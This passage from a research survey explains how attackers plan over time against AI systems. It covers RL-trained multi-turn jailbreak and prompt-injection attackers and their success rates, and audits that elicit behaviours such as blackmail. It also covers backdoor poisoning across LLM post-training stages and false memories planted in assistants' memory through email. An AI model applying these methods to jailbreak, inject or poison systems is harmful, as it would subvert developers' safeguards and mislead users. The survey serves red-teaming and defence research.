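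The most likely failure may be a minor one. In the original reward, a light collision counts as much as a fatal one, and once the attacker finds either, it only tries to make the path to it more likely. A developer who cares about severity can define failure more narrowly, for example as a collision above a certain speed. Moss and colleagues instead changed the reward so that larger errors in the predicted flight path scored higher, so their attacker no longer searched only for the most likely failure.

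The likelihood of one path also does not give the total probability of failure. In the invented example, suppose that 50 different severe errors could each cause a crash with probability 0.0001. Their combined probability would be 0.005, five times that of the three mild errors, but the search would still rank the mild errors first. Fixing that path would remove only a sixth of the total risk.

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer argue that the most likely failure is still informative because it sets an upper limit on the likelihood of any other single failure. This holds only if the search has found the most likely failure overall, and they note that it can get stuck on a local maximum. The limit also does not show how many other failures there are. The method is meant to find likely failures that developers can learn from. The 2021 driving paper states explicitly that the method does not aim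 to estimate the total probability of failure, and warns that starting from a simple simulator could make such an estimate much too low.

When disturbances are continuous, as with acceleration, the reported likelihoods are probability densities, not probabilities. They can rank paths of the same length within one model, but they can't serve as accident rates. For example, Lee and colleagues report a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for one near-collision, which does not mean that it would happen once in about 2 × 10¹⁷ flights.

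### What replaces likelihood when the disturbance is text

A sequential test of a language model doesn't have to measure how likely each input is. *Adversarial Moral Stress Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) samples stress factors from a set and adds more of them to the context in each round. Their order affects the result, so the test can reveal a decline that single-step tests would miss. But an attacker searching for likely failures needs some measure of how plausible a piece of text is.

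Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, use the probability that the target itself would have written the attacker's text. Their attacker continues an ordinary Reddit conversation, and the target, a language model without safety training, continues from there. The reward is

α U(reply) + ζ U(attack and reply) + γ log p(attack | conversation) / length

U is the probability that the content is unsafe, as estimated by the safety classifier Llama Guard 3. The second term covers texts that are harmless separately but harmful together. The last term is high when the attack has low perplexity, meaning that the target assigns the text a high probability. γ is a weight, not a discount factor, and changing it shifts the balance between the attack's success and its plausibility.

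Hardy and colleagues have the attacker write two continuations at each turn, let the target reply to both, and train the attacker to prefer the one with the higher reward. They report an attack success rate, measured as the share of unsafe generations, up to about five times that of earlier methods. On Llama-3.1 8B, the attack text was also 2.1 times as likely. The Llama Guard 3 classifier supplied both the training reward and the final score, so some of this success may come from text that misleads the classifier.

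A term that rewards plausibility can serve different purposes. In the aircraft study, it showed which accidents to expect. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) favours natural prompts because simple filters can block unnatural ones, so plausibility makes a deliberate attack harder to stop. Hardy and colleagues give both reasons and add that likely text makes better negative examples for training.

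Their score is divided by length, so it measures the average surprise per token (the short unit of text that a language model processes) rather than the likelihood of a failure in the original sense. If each token has a probability of 0.1, a text of 10 tokens has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ and one of 20 tokens has 10⁻²⁰, yet both receive the same score. The probability also comes from the target rather than from data on what its users write. The aircraft study could use records of real flights, and the closest equivalent for a chat model would be a model fitted to its users' messages.

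## How does an attacker learn to plan across a conversation or task?

An attacker can plan a sequence of moves in a conversation, much as it can in a simulator. If the target's weights stay fixed, the attacker faces the same kind of MDP as in the earlier chat attack, where each action is a message and each reply extends the conversation. The reward comes from a judge, usually a classifier or a second language model that scores the reply for harm. The reward can also correct the attacker's own behaviour, as in *MJ* (2026), where the attacker receives −1 when its safety training makes it refuse to write an attack.

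A language model writes its reply one token at a time. Belaire and colleagues therefore write the probability of a reply v, after conversation s and message a, as a product over its tokens:

P(v | s, a) = Πᵢ P(vᵢ | s, a, v₁, …, vᵢ₋₁)

Because s contains all earlier messages, an early one affects the probability of every later reply and can pay off several turns later.

Attacks with long-term goals are older than chat models. *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals* (Tretschk, Oh and Fritz, 2018) describes an attack on programs that play the video game Pong. The researchers trained a second network to slightly alter the images each player saw, leaving the player's weights unchanged. The reward was a point whenever the ball hit the middle fifth of the opponent's line. Aiming a shot takes several moves, so the network had to learn a sequence of alterations. The attacked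 players collected about as many of these points as players trained for that goal from the start. The attack required access to the player's internals during training, and Tretschk and colleagues note that an attacker would have to train again if the player were updated.

### Attackers that learn a single message

An attack can use RL without being sequential. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) formulates its prompt-injection attacker, AutoInject, as an MDP in which each action adds a token to the injected text. The state contains the attacker's goal, the user's task and the text written so far. The reward arrives only after the text is complete and the target has read it. The target does nothing while the text is being written, so the attacker makes only one choice in its interaction with the target, which is what text to inject. RL researchers call this kind of one-step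 problem a contextual bandit.

AutoInject learns between attempts, with up to 260 tries for each combination of user task and injected goal. Almost all early tries fail, so a second model compares each new text with the best one so far and estimates which is more likely to work. This gives some failures a higher reward than others. In AgentDojo, AutoInject succeeded in 58.0% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 11.5% against GPT-5 nano, compared with 23.6% and 1.6% for the best fixed templates. The templates did not adapt, so part of the difference comes from the number of tries.

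Chen and colleagues describe RL-Hammer, an earlier attacker that learns on one set of tasks and then writes injections for new ones. Nellessen and Kachman (2026) point out in *David vs. Goliath* that its output is still a fixed text in the data that the target reads.

Nellessen and Kachman's own attacker, Slingshot, can hold a conversation. It has no tools and talks to an agent that does, for example one with access to banking records. An attack succeeds if the agent makes a forbidden tool call, which the test environment can check without a judge. Against the model it trained on, Qwen2.5-32B, Slingshot succeeded in 67.0% of attempts on 41 new tasks, compared with 1.7% for the same attacker before training. (The baseline is low partly by design, because Nellessen and Kachman chose tasks on which the untrained attacker nearly always failed.)

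Nellessen and Kachman also trained one version of the attacker with up to three turns and another with a single, potentially longer message. Success rates peaked at 77.4% for the three-turn version and 73.1% for the single-turn version. The three-turn version rarely used its extra turns, and both ended up sending one short, command-like message of about 70 tokens. The reward may have contributed by discouraging cautious probing, since it fell by half if the judge found a refusal in the conversation. The result may also depend on the target. The single-turn version almost never succeeded against GPT-5 Nano or Claude 3 Haiku, and they did not report whether a longer conversation would have worked against those models.

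### Giving credit to early messages

The main difficulty in learning a longer plan is credit assignment. A success is rare and comes late, and the attacker has to work out which earlier messages contributed to it. Many of these attackers train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of conversations with the same goal and gives conversation i the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

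Training makes every message in a conversation more likely if the conversation's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If one of eight conversations succeeds, that conversation has an advantage of about 2.65 and the others have about −0.38 each. Every message in the successful conversation receives the 2.65, even if it contributed nothing to the success. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from them.

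With enough conversations, most of these errors cancel out, because a useless message appears about as often in failures as in successes. But this can take many conversations. In the earlier two-turn example, preparing first succeeds 20% of the time and making two direct attempts succeeds 9.75% of the time. The attacker would need about 95 conversations of each kind for the expected difference to be twice its standard error.

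He, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured how much individual turns contribute to an attack in *Not All Turns Matter*. They deleted one earlier exchange from a finished conversation, kept the attacker's last message and sampled a new final reply. In successful conversations, 47.1% of the deletions made the reply safe. In failed conversations, 5.9% of the deletions made the attack succeed. These shares are rough, because a new reply can differ by chance, and two exchanges that have the same effect will both look unnecessary when deleted one at a time.

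Their method, TRACE, gives more of the reward to turns whose deletion lowers the harm score most. In failed conversations, it assigns more of the penalty to messages that were unusually harmful or harmless for their stage, or that strayed from the goal. Its success rate was about a quarter higher than that of the strongest earlier RL attacker. He and colleagues also found that the right timing depends on the target. Attacks on Qwen2.5-7B could recover from an early refusal, while those on gpt-oss-20b rarely did. *TROJail* (2025) instead adds two rewards for intermediate messages, based on patterns seen in successful attacks. Such rewards arrive sooner but can mislead the attacker if the patterns do not hold for a new target.

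### Separating strategy from wording

A five-turn attack may contain hundreds of tokens but only five choices of strategy. The hierarchical RL method of Belaire and colleagues uses this to shorten the chain of decisions. A high-level policy reads the conversation and the goal and produces a guide for the next turn, such as a persona to adopt. A low-level policy then turns the guide into a message. A third network, the critic, learns the value of each guide g:

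Q(s, g) = E[ harm(reply) − harm(message) + γ V(s′) ]

V(s′) is the expected value of the conversation after the reply, and this term gives early guides credit for later results.

The low-level policy receives a reward for each token. To calculate it, the method masks the token, alone or together with one other, and measures how much the turn's score falls. The score includes the two harm terms above and a term for how closely the message follows the guide. The method keeps the target's reply fixed, so the reward reflects how the harm classifier responds to the words, not how the target would have replied to a different message.

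Belaire and colleagues tested the attacker on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. They gave the target model the whole conversation as context and counted an attack as successful if any of the target's replies within the turn limit was harmful.

| Target | Turn limit | Hierarchical RL | Best baseline | Low-level policy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 62.5% | 41.0% | – |
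| GPT-5.4-mini | 5 | 41.0% | 20.0% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30 | 95.0% | 86.1% | 35.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 30 | 86.5% | 81.7% | 24.5% |
| GPT-4o | 30 | 55.0% | 35.3% | 12.5% |

The seven baselines include PAIR, which repeatedly rewrites a message, and X-Teaming, in which several language models plan a conversation together. The last column shows a large benefit from the high-level policy at the same turn limit, so extra attempts do not explain it. Better planning may not fully explain it either, because the low-level policy alone also produced much less varied messages. Keeping both levels and setting γ to 0 would test planning more directly.

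In another ablation, removing the hierarchy reduced success on Llama-3.1-8B from 75.2% to 31.2%. This is weaker evidence about planning because the 75.2% was measured on a target that sees only the latest message, so an earlier message cannot prepare it for a later one.

Comparing targets with and without memory shows the effect of context more clearly, because the attacker has five turns in both cases. When the target had the whole conversation in its context, the attacker's success rate rose from 35.0% to 41.0% against GPT-5.4-mini but fell from 75.2% to 62.5% against Llama-3.1-8B.

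### Branching conversations during training

Separate conversations usually differ from the first message, which makes it hard to tell which difference affected the outcome. DialTree, the method in *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*, compares conversations that share a beginning. At each turn, the attacker writes four candidate messages, sends each to the target and continues from each reply. The method drops branches that are malformed or off topic and, if too many remain, keeps a random selection. Each remaining path through the tree counts as one conversation, with a reward of 1 if a classifier labels any reply harmful and 0 otherwise.

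Suppose a group consists of four conversations with the same first two messages, and one succeeds. Its advantage is 1.73, and each of the others has an advantage of −0.58. The shared messages receive all four values, which cancel out. The third message of the successful conversation receives only the positive value, so the attacker learns mainly from the turn where the conversations diverge. In a larger group that includes conversations with other openings, the shared messages gain credit if the conversations that continue from them do better than the group's average.

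The attacker trained against only one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. The tests used 12 other models and 200 HarmBench requests, with one conversation of up to five turns per request and no branching. GPT-4o judged the replies, and only its highest harm score counted as a success. The average success rate was 81.5%, ranging from 53.5% on gpt-oss-20b to 90% on GPT-4.1-mini. X-Teaming, the best of eight baselines, averaged about 37%.

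In a smaller version of the experiment with three targets, training without branching lowered the success rate by 9.8 percentage points. Keeping branching but removing all pruning lowered it by 25 points, so clean training data mattered more than branching. Without further measures, over 70% of the attacker's outputs became malformed during training. This is probably another credit assignment error, in which the penalty for a failed conversation also makes the attacker less likely to use the correct format. DialTree therefore does not apply that penalty to formatting tokens.

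Attack success rose as the turn limit increased from one to five, then fell slightly at seven. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization* suggests that at seven turns the final reward came too late to guide learning. The earlier rise does not by itself show that the attacker learned to plan, because each extra turn also gives it another chance to succeed.

### Estimating where a conversation is heading

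Learned value estimates can guide a search without any change to the attacker's weights. Jao and Lampinen (2026), in *Value Probes*, apply this to audits, in which an auditor model tries to bring out unwanted behaviour, such as blackmail or encouraging a user's delusions. A judge gives each reply a score r from 0 to 1, and the value of a conversation is

V(s) = r(s) + 0.9 × (average value of the continuations tried from s)

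If three successive replies score 0, 0 and 1, their values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The first exchange therefore gets credit for behaviour that appears two turns later. A second version uses the best continuation instead of the average, but this change made little difference except on the smallest model.

Jao and Lampinen train a linear probe to predict this value as a weighted sum of the target's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The audit keeps four conversations open. At each turn, the auditor proposes two messages for each conversation, the target replies to all eight, and the four conversations with the highest predicted value continue. Over 12 turns, the target writes 96 replies.

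The targets were Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The baseline was Petri, a standard tool in which the auditor itself decides whether to continue or go back, with the same token budget. The outcome was the highest judge score in each audit, averaged over 18 behaviours, rather than a success rate. Searches guided by probes averaged 0.79 to 0.85, which was 0.22 to 0.34 higher than Petri.

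Jao and Lampinen ran the same search but chose the four surviving conversations at random, to see where the gain came from. The random version beat Petri by 0.24 on the smallest model and 0.15 on the other two, so most of the improvement came from exploring several branches. Choosing with the probe added another 0.06 to 0.10. Both searches had the same number of branches and turns, so this extra gain came from better choices. It is less clear that the probe has to look ahead, because Jao and Lampinen tested only a discount factor of 0.9. A probe trained to predict only the current score might do as well.

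Probes trained on audits of the 4-billion-parameter model also worked on the newer Gemma 4 31B, raising the average score to 0.79, compared with 0.68 for random selection. A developer could therefore prepare a search before a new model has shown any bad behaviour. Most outsiders could not use the probes on a commercial model, because the probes require access to its activations.

### Multi-turn attacks at equal budgets

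*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five multi-turn attacks under controlled conditions to separate the quality of an attack from its number of attempts. These attacks follow prompted procedures and do not train with RL. Each attack ran first with its original settings and up to 50 messages to the target, then with at most 10 messages and no restarts. Zhang and colleagues also checked how many successes remained when three different judges had to agree. The table shows the share of 159 HarmBench requests that succeeded against GPT-5.

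| Attack | Original settings | At most 10 messages | At most 10 messages, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |

Crescendo, which gradually leads a harmless conversation towards the harmful request, moved from last place to second. For Foot-In-The-Door, the judge mattered even more than the budget. The two attacks that did best under the strictest conditions, X-Teaming and Crescendo, both write each message after reading the target's previous replies. Zhang and colleagues think this may explain their success, which would fit the advantage of closed-loop plans in the earlier example.

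Their experiment compares multi-turn attacks with one another, not with repeated single messages. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports success rates of 86% over five turns and 35% in a single turn. But five independent attempts, each with a 35% chance of success, would succeed at least once 88% of the time, so repetition alone could explain the whole gain. Repetition would achieve less if some requests were much harder than others, in which case the conversation may have added something. *MultiBreak* (2026) finds that the advantage over single messages grows with the number of turns, but it groups conversations by how many turns a successful attack needed, which probably favours the longer ones.

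DialTree provides better evidence that a multi-turn attack can do better without more attempts. In testing, it sent at most five messages per request, while PAIR and a related method that also refines a single message sent around 40 and succeeded far less often. However, DialTree's attacker had trained for the task and those two had not, so the comparison does not show how much the extra turns helped. Slingshot offers a fairer comparison because both of its versions trained with RL, and the three-turn version peaked only about four points higher. The kind of goal may matter, since one message can be enough to trigger a tool call, while a harmful text can build up over several replies.

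## How can an attacker steer a model that is still learning?

If a model keeps learning from new data, an attacker can tamper with some of that data to change the model's weights, which the attacks in the previous section left unchanged. Researchers call this tampering data poisoning. For example, an online shop may update its recommendation model with every new review, and almost anyone can write one.

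An attacker who alters training data has to decide how much to alter and when. Each altered item changes the weights a little, and later items update the weights that earlier ones produced. Clean data in between may undo some of the change.

### The learner as a system to be controlled

Zhu (2018), in *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning*, treats poisoning as a problem of optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system towards a goal at the lowest cost. The system has a state, and at each step the controller chooses an input that changes it. In poisoning, the learner is the system, its weights w are the state, and each training item is a control input. The learning rule determines how the state changes. With gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, it is

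w′ = w − η ∇ℓ(w, x, y)

Here ℓ is the model's error on an item with features x and label y. The gradient ∇ℓ points in the direction that increases the error fastest, so the learner steps the opposite way, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step.

The attacker looks for the sequence of items with the lowest total cost, which is the sum of a running cost at every step and a terminal cost at the end. The running cost usually measures how far the altered item is from the clean one, since large changes take more effort and are easier to detect. The terminal cost measures how far the final model is from what the attacker wants.

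If the learner trains on a whole dataset at once, the attacker can act only once, which Zhu calls a degenerate one-step control problem. The same mathematics covers an attacker who alters an RL agent's rewards. It also covers adversarial training, in which the owner steers the model by choosing training items, as developers do when they patch a model after an attack.

An attacker who doesn't know the learning rule can use RL instead of the classical methods, provided that they can probe the learner. Zhu also notes that real learning rules are complex and nonlinear, which makes the control problem hard to solve, and that most of this work leaves out an opponent who reacts strategically. The control view suggests one general defence, which is to limit how much influence outsiders have over the learner.

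### A poisoning plan in two steps

Suppose that a learner keeps a single number θ and updates it with each item a by the rule

θ′ = 0.5θ + 0.5a

The model starts at θ = 0, and all clean items are 0. The attacker wants θ = 1 after two steps and incurs a penalty equal to the square of each alteration.

The attacker can solve this backwards, as in the earlier two-turn conversation. Whatever θ is before the last step, the last item has to be 2 − θ. A first item a₀ leaves θ at 0.5a₀, so the second item has to be 2 − 0.5a₀. The attacker minimizes the sum of the squared items, a₀² + (2 − 0.5a₀)², by choosing a₀ = 0.8, which makes the second item 1.6.

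| Plan | First item | Second item | θ after each step | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over both steps | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.4, then 1 | 0.64 + 2.56 = 3.2 |
| Last step only | 0 | 2 | 0, then 1 | 4 |
| First step only | 4 | 0 | 2, then 1 | 16 |

An attacker that considered only the current step would leave the first item alone, because altering it carries a penalty of 0.64 and brings no immediate benefit. The attacker would then incur a penalty of 4 at the end.

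If a filter rejects every item above 1.8, the spread plan still works, but an attacker that acts only at the last step can raise θ only to 0.9. Lowering the limit to 1.5 would raise the cost of a two-step plan only slightly, to 3.25, with items of 1 and 1.5. Ruling out every two-step plan requires a limit below about 1.33, but an attacker with more time can still succeed. For example, four items of 1.1 bring θ to 1.03. A filter that checks each item separately is guaranteed to keep θ below 1 only if its limit is 1 or lower.

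### Planning against a stream of data

Wang and Chaudhuri's *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (2018), an early paper on this problem, studies an attacker who knows the entire data stream in advance, including its order, and can alter a limited number of items. Attackers that used the order did significantly more harm than those that ignored it. Learners whose learning rate fell quickly were more vulnerable, probably because later clean items had too little effect to undo earlier damage.

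In *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, Zhang and colleagues took away this foresight. At each step the attacker sees the learner's weights θ and the clean item z that has just arrived, which together form the state of an MDP. It replaces z with a, the weights become θ′ = f(θ, a), and the environment draws the next clean item from a distribution P. The attacker minimizes the discounted sum of the running cost

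g(θ, z, a) = λ g_nef(θ) + g_per(z, a)

The first term measures how far the model is from the attacker's goal, and the second measures how much the attacker altered the item. λ sets the balance between them. The goal may be to pull the model towards a chosen set of weights, to push it away from a good one, or to plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only on special inputs. The goal counts at every step here, but in the two-step example it counted only at the end.

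The attacker knows the learning rule f but not P, so it estimates P from the items it has seen. One of the two methods in the paper plans again at every step:

1. Draw a possible sequence of future items from the estimate.
2. Find the alterations with the lowest total cost over the next h steps.
3. Make only the first of these alterations.
4. Observe the next real item, update the estimate and start again.

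An attacker using model predictive control commits to only one action at a time, so it can correct a bad forecast at the next step.

The other method is deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). Q-learning compares the values of all actions, which is impossible when an item can take any value on a continuous scale. DDPG instead trains two networks, an actor that chooses the action and a critic that estimates the action's long-term cost in a given state. The critic's gradient shows how a small change to the action would affect the estimated cost, and training uses this to adjust the actor to lower that cost. DDPG does not need a formula for f, but its policy still takes the learner's weights as input. Zhang and colleagues trained it once before each attack and then applied it without further planning.

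Not knowing P makes the attack less efficient. Let ε be the difference between the estimated and true distributions, summed over all possible items, and let C be the highest possible cost of one step. Zhang and colleagues prove that an attacker with the best policy for its estimate pays at most

γCε / (1 − γ)²

more than an attacker that knows P. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from the future costs that a wrong forecast can affect, which total at most C/(1 − γ). The other comes from repeating the error at every step. If the stream draws from a finite set of items, four times as many samples halve the bound.

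The bound is too loose to explain how well the attacks worked. The experiments used a discount factor of γ = 0.99, so the total cost cannot exceed 100C, while the bound is 9,900Cε. The bound is therefore informative only if ε is below about 0.01. For a stream with 100 distinct items, the paper's formula would require about 1.4 million samples to guarantee an ε that small with 95% confidence. In the tests on real data, the attackers had 1,000 samples beforehand and often came close to the best possible result.

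In the simplest experiment, the learner estimated the centres of two clusters of numbers, one around −1 and the other around +1. Its estimates started at −2 and +2, so clean data pulled them inwards, while the attacker tried to push them out to −3 and +3. Each attack ran on the same 500 items.

| Attacker | Total cost |
|---|---|
| No attack | 3,643 |
| Greedy: minimizes the cost of the current step | 3,372 |
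| DDPG, trained once | 1,267 |
| Replanning, 100 steps ahead | 1,265 |
| Clairvoyant: knows all future items | 1,256 |

Replanning and DDPG both achieved more than 99% of the possible saving, compared with 11% for the greedy attacker. Both methods made large alterations at the start to move the estimates quickly, then small ones to hold the estimates in place. The greedy attacker altered each item slightly and never got the estimates near its target.

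Zhang and colleagues ran ten more tests on real data with two kinds of simple learner. Replanning matched the clairvoyant attacker in the seven tests where it could look 80 steps ahead. In the other three, computing time limited it to 20 steps, and DDPG did better than replanning. In all ten, the greedy attack was only slightly better than no attack.

However, the greedy attacker was a weak baseline in half of these tests. For one of the two learners, the paper's objective function uses the weights from before the current update, so altering the current item cannot improve the result. A greedy attacker that minimized this function exactly would leave every item unchanged.

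*Attacks on Online Learners* (Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti, 2023) tests an improved greedy attacker that alters labels instead of features. At each step, it minimizes its current cost plus a weighted penalty for falling short of its goal at the next step. It calibrates the weight on past data. The attacker's average cost was just above that of the clairvoyant attacker and below that of an RL attacker. In the simplest case, the right weight is roughly the number of steps over which an altered label affects the learner, about 50 in the paper's settings. The weight serves as a rough value function, which lets the attacker account for the future without planning.

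The two studies also measured different phases of an attack. Margiotta and colleagues averaged the cost after the learner had settled under a very long attack, while Zhang and colleagues reported totals that depend mostly on the first few hundred steps. Detailed planning probably helps most when the attacker has a deadline or has to move the model quickly.

Margiotta and colleagues also calculated that a simple linear learner trained on very large batches (groups of items processed together) settles at a fraction 1/(1 + c) of the way from the clean model to the attacker's target, where c is the penalty for altering labels. If the attacker wants every label reversed, the learner passes the halfway point when c drops below 1. Its accuracy is perfect when c is above 1 and zero when c is below 1, so a developer who watched only accuracy would get little warning.

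Small batches help an attacker that applies the same alteration to a whole batch. At c = 1, the greedy attacker moves the learner 75% of the way when items arrive one at a time and 55% when they arrive in batches of ten. Mixing in trusted data hinders the attacker, and is one way to apply Zhu's advice to limit an outsider's influence. With large batches, halving the share of items that the attacker can reach has the same effect as doubling c.

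All of these attackers know the learner's weights at every step. Wang and Chaudhuri defend such assumptions by arguing that attackers can often reverse-engineer a system and that its security should not depend on secrecy. That is a good reason to test defences against a well-informed attacker, but the secrecy and size of commercial models remain obstacles to real attacks. Even with a small neural network, Margiotta and colleagues gave their RL attacker only the last layer of weights, because the full set was too large an input.

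### Attacks on a model that many devices train

In federated learning, an attacker can see the model's weights without breaking into anything. Many devices, such as phones, train a shared model without sharing their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to a random selection of devices. Each device trains the model on its own data and returns the change in weights, and the server combines these updates. An attacker who controls one of these devices can return any update.

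In *Learning to Backdoor Federated Learning*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained an RL attacker that controlled 5 of 100 devices. The attacker tried to make an image classifier mislabel marked images, such as reading a marked 1 as a 7, while still classifying unmarked images correctly. The server selected ten devices per round, so about 58% of rounds would include no malicious device, and this backdoor had to persist through the clean training in those rounds.

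In the MDP, the state is the shared model's weights and the malicious devices that the server has selected. The action is the set of updates those devices send. The reward increases with the model's performance on both the normal task and the backdoor after the server has applied its defences. To make the problem manageable, Li and colleagues reduced the state to the last two hidden layers and the number of selected attackers. They reduced the action to six settings for a fixed procedure that generates the update, such as the share of poisoned data and how closely the update should resemble a clean one.

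A live system gives the attacker too few chances to learn by trial and error, so the malicious devices simulate the system, using their own data in place of everyone else's. The attacker trained for 80,000 steps in this simulator before acting on the real system. Li and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the server's defence, the training method, the number of devices and the share selected in each round.

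Backdoor accuracy is the share of marked images that the model misclassifies as the attacker intended. Against two defences, Krum and Median, which combine updates in ways that reduce the influence of outliers, the RL attack reached about 100% backdoor accuracy within 100 rounds. The accuracy of a standard attack that does not plan ahead fluctuated and never reached that level against either defence. A third defence, norm-bounding, limits the size of each update. Against it, the RL attack reached about 100% after 220 rounds, and the standard attack never exceeded 50%.

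In another test, all attacks stopped after round 100 and the server used no special defence. By round 300, the RL attacker's backdoor still worked on 80% of marked images, compared with less than 40% for the three other attacks. This suggests that planning helps, because the effect was measured long after the last action. But part of the gain may have come from the RL attacker adjusting its settings in each round, while the others kept theirs fixed. Anticipate, one of the three other attacks, simulates the next five steps, and its backdoor lasted longer than those of the two that do not look ahead.

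The method depends heavily on a correct simulator. The attack failed when the attacker assumed that the server averaged the updates but the server actually used norm-bounding. The attacker had learned to send aggressive updates, which norm-bounding easily neutralized. Seeing the weights was therefore not enough without knowing the defence.

These experiments used small image classifiers and are now mainly of historical interest, but newer work still uses control theory. *Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) uses sliding mode control to degrade a shared model by a chosen amount at a chosen speed. The attacker can also change its goal during the attack.

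### Poisoning successive stages of training

Many models learn in stages instead of updating after every item. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) reports that partly poisoned data harmed an image classifier more when it learned its tasks one after another than when it learned them all together. Joint training mixes the poisoned examples with clean examples of other classes, whereas a model that learns in sequence sees only the poisoned task for a while.

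A defender can also use the sequence of tasks. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) assumes a strong attacker that knows the current model and dataset. If the defender checks each task against others, the learner still converges as long as the number of poisoned tasks grows more slowly than the total number of tasks.

Developers train language models first on example answers and then on human preferences between pairs of answers. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, poisoned both stages. In the first, they added a trigger phrase to some harmful requests and replaced the refusals with harmful answers. In the second, they swapped the preferred and rejected answers whenever the trigger appeared. The table shows results for Qwen3 1.7B, a small model, when the second stage used direct preference optimization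 (DPO), which trains the model directly on the pairs. The success rate is the percentage of the time that the finished model answers harmful test requests containing the trigger.

| Poisoned refusals, first stage | Poisoned pairs, second stage | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Poisoning 2% of the refusals was enough to raise the attack's success rate above 90% right after the first stage. Clean preference training then brought the rate close to zero, so a developer might think the backdoor was gone. But when the second stage was poisoned too, the first-stage poison made the second-stage poison more effective. The second stage also influenced the result more than the first, much as the last item counts double in the two-step example.

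Splitting the poison between the two stages gave a modest gain, from 92.8% to 100%. The poisoning rates are percentages of different datasets, so equal totals do not mean equal numbers of altered examples. The advantage was much clearer when the second stage trained a separate reward model on the preferences and then used RL. In the larger models, poisoning both stages worked, although poisoning either one alone had almost no effect. Even the combined attack did not work on Qwen3 1.7B.

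Sanderson and colleagues describe the threat as several attackers whose efforts add up, but these results come from a single attacker that uses the same trigger in both stages. When two attackers used different triggers, the later poison dominated. The attack does not use RL, and it does not adapt to the model's progress because the share of poison in each stage is fixed in advance.

The attack requires access to two datasets, but not to the weights. *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (2025) notes that attackers are usually assumed to control only one stage and to know nothing about later data or algorithms. On that assumption, clean preference training would have removed most of the first-stage poison's effect in Sanderson and colleagues' experiments.

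Controlling when the model sees the poison within a stage may be harder still. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) suggests that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data to learn the attack. Concentrating the same poison in fewer batches gives the model fewer such updates. The distribution of the poison also affected how quickly later clean training weakened the backdoor. Someone who plants text on public websites cannot choose when, or in which batch, a developer will use it.

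### Poisoning an agent's memory

An agent with long-term memory can change without training, because it writes notes in one session and reads them in later ones. In control theory terms, its memory is the state and the text it reads is the input. An attacker can supply some of that text through a web page or an email.

*MemoryDojo* (2026) tests attacks on an agent's memory over a sequence of sessions, starting with an empty memory. The attacker adds text once, to the result of a tool call in one session. The agent then continues with ordinary tasks, and the benchmark records whether the agent carries out the attacker's goal in any of them. This one addition can affect many later steps, but the attacker cannot react to what the agent does.

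*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a memory-poisoning attack succeeds only if the agent stores the relevant content, retrieves it later and acts on it. If each step independently succeeded 80% of the time, the whole attack would succeed about 51% of the time. Agents may also summarize or filter what they store, and *MemPoison* (2026) argues that earlier attacks fail against such selective memory because they relied on simplifying assumptions. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) nevertheless reports an average success rate of about 50% for its attacks on two agents, and finds that existing defences against prompt injection do not solve the problem.

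Attackers can use RL to develop these attacks in a simulator, as in federated learning. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker called MemGhost to plant a false memory in a personal assistant with a single email. They trained it on a local imitation of the assistant in varied configurations. The reward depended on whether the assistant stored the false memory and whether its visible reply revealed this.

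The final test was stricter than the reward, because the false memory also had to influence the assistant's behaviour in a later session. MemGhost succeeded in 87.5% of 56 new cases against the open personal agent OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% against an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Code SDK with Sonnet 4.6.

MemGhost requires much less knowledge than attacks that read a learner's weights at every step. The attacker does not know which language model the assistant uses, what its memory contains or when it will read the email, and receives no feedback. The attack assumes that the victim uses an assistant of a familiar design, doesn't see the assistant's tool calls and rarely checks its stored memory, which is plausible for many users. The drawback is that the attacker can act only once, so MemGhost, like AutoInject, solves a one-step problem, even though the effect comes later.

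An attacker may be able to steer a model without planting anything false. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) examines a defence that writes its own security rules after it observes a harmful event. The attacker stages a genuine attack, and the defence stores a rule that blocks the attack but also causes a lasting loss of service.

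## What changes when the defence responds to the attack?

A defence that follows a fixed rule, even a complicated one, gives the attacker a stable problem. If the defence reacts, or its owner retrains it after each attack, a plan that worked before may fail. How much this hurts the attacker depends on how easy the problem was when the defence was fixed.

### Attack and defence when the target is fixed

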